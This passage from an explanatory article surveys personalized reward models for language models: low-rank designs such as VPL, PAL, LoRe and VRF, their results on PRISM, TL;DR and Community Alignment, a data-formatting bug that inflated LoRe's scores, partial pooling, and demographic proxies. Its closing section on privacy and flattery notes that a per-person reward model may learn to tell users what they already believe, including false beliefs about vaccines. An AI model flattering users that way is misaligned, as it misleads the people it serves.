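The average weights give the two options nearly equal chances of being chosen, although Ben and Carla have clear and opposite preferences. Once a developer knows f, they need to estimate only two numbers for each new person, which takes far fewer labels than training a new reward model.

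Those labels must come from comparisons in which length and caution vary separately. If the longer answer were always more cautious by as much as it was longer, only the sum of the two weights would affect anyone's choices. Carla's weights add up to −0.5, so her choices would look the same as those of someone with a weight of 0.5 on length and −1 on caution.

In practice, training finds f and the weights together, without anyone naming the dimensions in advance. Many different combinations of the two give exactly the same rewards, so a learned dimension may mix length, caution and several other properties.

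### Four designs

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an encoder network to turn a person's earlier choices into a vector. The reward model takes this vector as input along with the answer. Training adds random noise to the vector so that the model learns sensible rewards for people outside the training data. When each person supplies only a few choices, however, the reward model can learn to score answers without using the vector.

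One version of PAL (Daiwei Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives each person an ideal point in the same space as the answers, and answers closer to it score higher. An ideal point can represent a preference for answers of about 150 words, while a single weight on length can only represent a preference for longer or shorter ones. Each person's ideal point is a mix of a few points that everyone shares, so the model only has to learn the proportions of the mix for a new person.

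*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the low-rank form directly and requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. With a single dimension, everyone would then rank the answers identically, so the model needs a second to represent people who dislike what others like. Barreto and colleagues' reward features have the same structure but allow negative weights. Both methods learn f from many raters, freeze it, and fit only the weights for a new person.

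Barreto and colleagues also worked out how many raters and labels the training stage needs. For m raters with n labels each, when m is large, their limit on how far the measured error can be from the true error is roughly proportional to

√[(V_within / n + V_between) / m]

V_within is how much the model's error varies across a single rater's labels, and V_between is how much its average error varies between raters. If the two are equal, collecting 6,000 labels from 600 raters who give ten each, instead of 60 who give 100 each, cuts the limit by about two-thirds.

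Taken literally, the formula favors collecting one label per draw from the rater population, but its calculation allows the same person to be drawn repeatedly. In a large population, hardly anyone would be drawn more than once, and we can't learn anything about a person's lasting taste from one choice. The formula is a good reason to recruit widely, but each rater still has to provide enough labels to estimate their weights.

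### Simulated raters

Barreto and colleagues tested reward features on simulated people who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length and number of adverbs. With ten labels from each of 500 new people, the reward-feature model predicted about 70% of their choices. Fitting new weights for each person to the features of a pooled reward model did no better than the pooled model itself. Training on pooled ratings apparently does little to make a model represent properties whose effects cancel out across the population.

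The researchers also gave two large language models from 2024 ten labels per person, and their predictions were no better than chance. Newer models may do better, but *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that information about a user is valuable but hard to use reliably.

Barreto and colleagues then used existing reward models as raters, with 50 labels from each new rater. Reward features matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. This test favored personal models because the researchers had kept only the examples on which at least three of the eight or ten raters disagreed with the majority.

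Simulated people can also make personalization look easy because they usually follow their preferences without error. PersonalLLM, a popular test, builds each simulated user from a mixture of ten reward models and compares that user's favorite answer with their least favorite. Bose and colleagues used 45 labels per person for training and nine for each new person. For users with very different tastes, LoRe predicted 93.8% of choices, against 86.4% for the pooled model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a different language model and reported 89.0% for LoRe and 90.4% for the pooled model. The paper's own method, variational reward factorization (VRF), reached 95.3%.

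### Results on real people

The same researchers also tested these methods on PRISM and on TL;DR, a dataset in which workers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly, averaged over people in the training data and new people.

| Test | Labels per person | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 2025 test | about 4 | 62.5 | 61.4 | 64.9 | 71.0 | – |
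| PRISM, 2026 rerun | from about 6 conversations | 60.1 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
| TL;DR, 2025 test | 150, or 50 if new | 63.7 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 66.5 | – |
| TL;DR, 2026 rerun | 150 | 60.9 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 62.9 |

LoRe's gain of 8.5 points on PRISM, with only four labels per person, is probably not real. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that LoRe's published code stored the chosen answer as plain text and the rejected answer as a list. This put brackets and quotation marks around every rejected answer, so the reward model could pick the chosen one from the punctuation alone. Fixing the error lowered accuracy on new data from about 98% to 59%, no better than the general-purpose reward model used as the starting point. LoRe's developers told Eldagla and colleagues that the error had affected LoRe's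 published results.

The rerun is more believable. VPL did worse than the pooled model on both datasets, PAL did slightly better, and VRF gained 1.7 points on PRISM and 2.0 on TL;DR. The TL;DR results come from few workers, because Bose and colleagues found only 40 with at least 50 labels.

VRF represents each person as a range of possible tastes, and this range narrows as the person makes more choices. Its predictions are less confident when the range covers several different styles. VRF's lead over PAL for new PRISM participants was largest, at 1.9 points, when it had only one earlier choice from each person. One choice reveals very little about someone's taste, so at least part of this lead probably comes from a better model of what people have in common.

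*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) notes the same conflict in the wider literature, where some studies report gains from personalization and others find that pooled models do as well or better.

### Removing the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues designed a more direct test. They divided each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

After training, they set every δ to zero and checked how much accuracy fell. This separates what the model learned about individuals from improvements in the shared reward.

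Their main data came from Community Alignment, a dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) and collected from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose the best of four answers, and the median participant made 67 such choices, compared with 19 comparisons in PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues used 200 English-language participants with a median of 225 pairs each. Each choice produces three pairs, so 225 pairs probably represent about 75 choices. Only three-fifths of the pairs went into training.

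The full model predicted about 67% of new choices, three percentage points more than the general-purpose reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the improvement came from the shared part. Personal weights didn't help even for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs. On PRISM, too, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen person's did.

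The researchers then kept the shared part fixed and fitted personal weights for 60 new people.

| Pairs from each new person | Shared part only | With personal part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Two tests checked whether the method could detect individual taste. The first used 60 simulated people with known and often opposed preferences, and each person's own weights predicted their choices about 40 points better than someone else's did. The second planted opposed preferences in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with about 15 pairs per person.

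These checks make it unlikely that the participants had strong, opposed tastes of the kind the researchers planted. They are less informative about other kinds of taste, because in both checks the preferences followed directions in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the frozen general-purpose reward model produces for each answer. If real people care about something the embeddings leave out, the method would miss it and still pass both checks. Barreto and colleagues' failed attempt to personalize a pooled model's features suggests this could happen, and Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out weaker or differently encoded preferences.

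### Reading a small gain

If a pooled model predicts 65% of choices and a personal one 66%, people may have little lasting taste of their own, or the personal model may have failed to learn it. Occasion noise also limits the gain, as the repeat correlation does for ratings. For choices, the highest possible accuracy is E[max(p, 1 − p)], averaged over people and comparisons, where p is the probability that a person picks the first option. Repeating each comparison gives a rough estimate of this limit. Abercrombie and colleagues found that 25% of answers changed. At that rate, a perfect personal model could reach 85% if people were equally likely to slip on every item, but only 75% if they had no view on half the items and answered the rest consistently.

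Pooled models reach about 60% accuracy on PRISM. If its participants are similarly consistent, there seems to be plenty of room for improvement, but individual taste accounts for only part of it. A better shared model can provide the rest, as it did on Community Alignment.

Collecting more labels from each person helps distinguish weak taste from insufficient data. If people have lasting tastes that an individual model can represent, its advantage over a pooled model should grow as each person makes more choices. Differences between people can be hard to detect from a few labels. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of four people had written a label and explanation. It was right 57% of the time from one example and 96% from the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. Much of this accuracy could come from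 writing style, because the explanations differed in length and in how often they used words such as "might", so the result doesn't show that taste is as easy to recognize.

More labels won't help if the answers being compared are too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both answers are secular, the rater's choice can't show which kind they want. On everyday prompts, most sets of four answers from the language models they tested included none that reflected traditional values. When one model was told to write all four answers together and represent diverse values, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%.

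This is a plausible reason for the small gains on PRISM, whose answers came from ordinary sampling. It is less convincing for Community Alignment, because the team used the new instruction to write three of the four opening answers. That personalization didn't help there is therefore stronger evidence that differences in taste were small or hard to represent.

### Why partial pooling helps

Suppose we want to know how much each person likes long answers. We could give everyone the population's average weight, or estimate each person's weight from their own labels alone. Partial pooling combines the two:

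estimate = average + s × (person's own estimate − average)

Let T be the variance of true weights between people and N/n the error variance of an estimate from n labels. The expected squared error is (1 − s)²T + s²N/n, which is smallest at

s = T / (T + N/n)

A rater's estimate starts close to the average and moves toward their own data as they provide more labels. The table uses T = 0.1 and N = 2.

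| Labels | Error with the average | Error with own labels only | Share of own estimate used | Error with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.080 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 83% | 0.017 |

With the right s, partial pooling does better than both extremes whenever people differ and their labels contain noise. But a developer has to estimate T and N, and a poor estimate can remove the advantage. The average may also be a bad starting point if people fall into opposed groups, because few people are near it.

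Eldagla and colleagues penalize large personal weights. Their model predicted 72.5% of the choices it trained on and 67% of new ones. LoRe, which fits each person's weights separately, predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of new ones, so it had largely memorized its training data. The penalty didn't prevent a loss of accuracy for new people who had rated five pairs, perhaps because the researchers had tuned it on people with many more. PReF, another low-rank method in Lee and colleagues' comparison, had a similar problem. For PersonalLLM's most diverse users, it predicted 94.4% of choices by people in the training data but only 81.1% of choices by new people, compared with 90.5% for the pooled model on new people.

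VRF pulls its estimates of raters' preferences toward several common types instead of one average, which should help if raters fall into opposed groups. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly, and tests it on PRISM and TL;DR.

### Can a demographic group stand in for a person?

Using a group's average would require no personal labels, but it works only if the group's members have similar tastes. Suppose demographic traits explain a tenth of the variation in taste among the opinionated raters from earlier. Adding group averages to a model of shared preference would then raise the variance it explains from 30% to only 33%, far below the 60% limit for a personal model.

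Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics help predict individual toxicity ratings in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023). They added layers for traits such as gender and education to a model, and accuracy didn't improve significantly. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and another team gave language models raters' demographic profiles while training them on five tasks. The profiles improved predictions, but mostly because the models learned the habits of particular raters. A detailed profile may fit only one person in a dataset, in which case a model can use it to identify that person.

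Nationality is also a rough predictor of a rater's taste. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people within each country differed widely in whether they preferred answers with traditional or secular values.

*CommunityBench* (2026) reports a more favorable result for groups. A language model trained on the preferences of various communities simulated individuals' survey answers more accurately than a model given each person's demographics in the prompt. The comparison didn't include a model given many of the person's own choices, so it doesn't show that community data can replace personal data. A group average could still be a sensible starting point for partial pooling when a new person has given no labels.

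### Privacy and flattery

A personal reward model needs a record of what each person prefers, and a preference for religious consolation or for one side of a political argument can reveal a lot about them. Barreto and colleagues point out that training needs only an arbitrary number for each rater instead of a name, and that a user's weights can be learned locally, with only the general features trained centrally. These measures would reduce the privacy risk, but removing names doesn't make people anonymous. Chen and colleagues' classifier could recognize a person from 50 annotations, although it had only four people to choose from and could use their written explanations.

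The other objection is that a model trained to please one person may learn to tell them what they already believe. A pooled model can also reward flattery if most raters enjoy it, but raters with opposed views push its reward in different directions, which can't happen in a model trained on one person. If someone prefers answers that support a false belief about vaccines, predicting that preference more accurately makes the problem worse.

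A developer can reply that personalization needn't cover everything. A grieving person who wants a reply that draws on their faith is asking for a suitable kind of comfort, which a model can give without saying anything false. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding dimensions for agreed standards such as safety and factual accuracy, and a developer could give these the same weight for everyone while letting the weights on length or tone vary. This is harder with learned dimensions, because one that appears to measure warmth may also measure agreement with the user's opinions. The developer would have to test whether changing a person's weights changes the factual content of the answers they receive.
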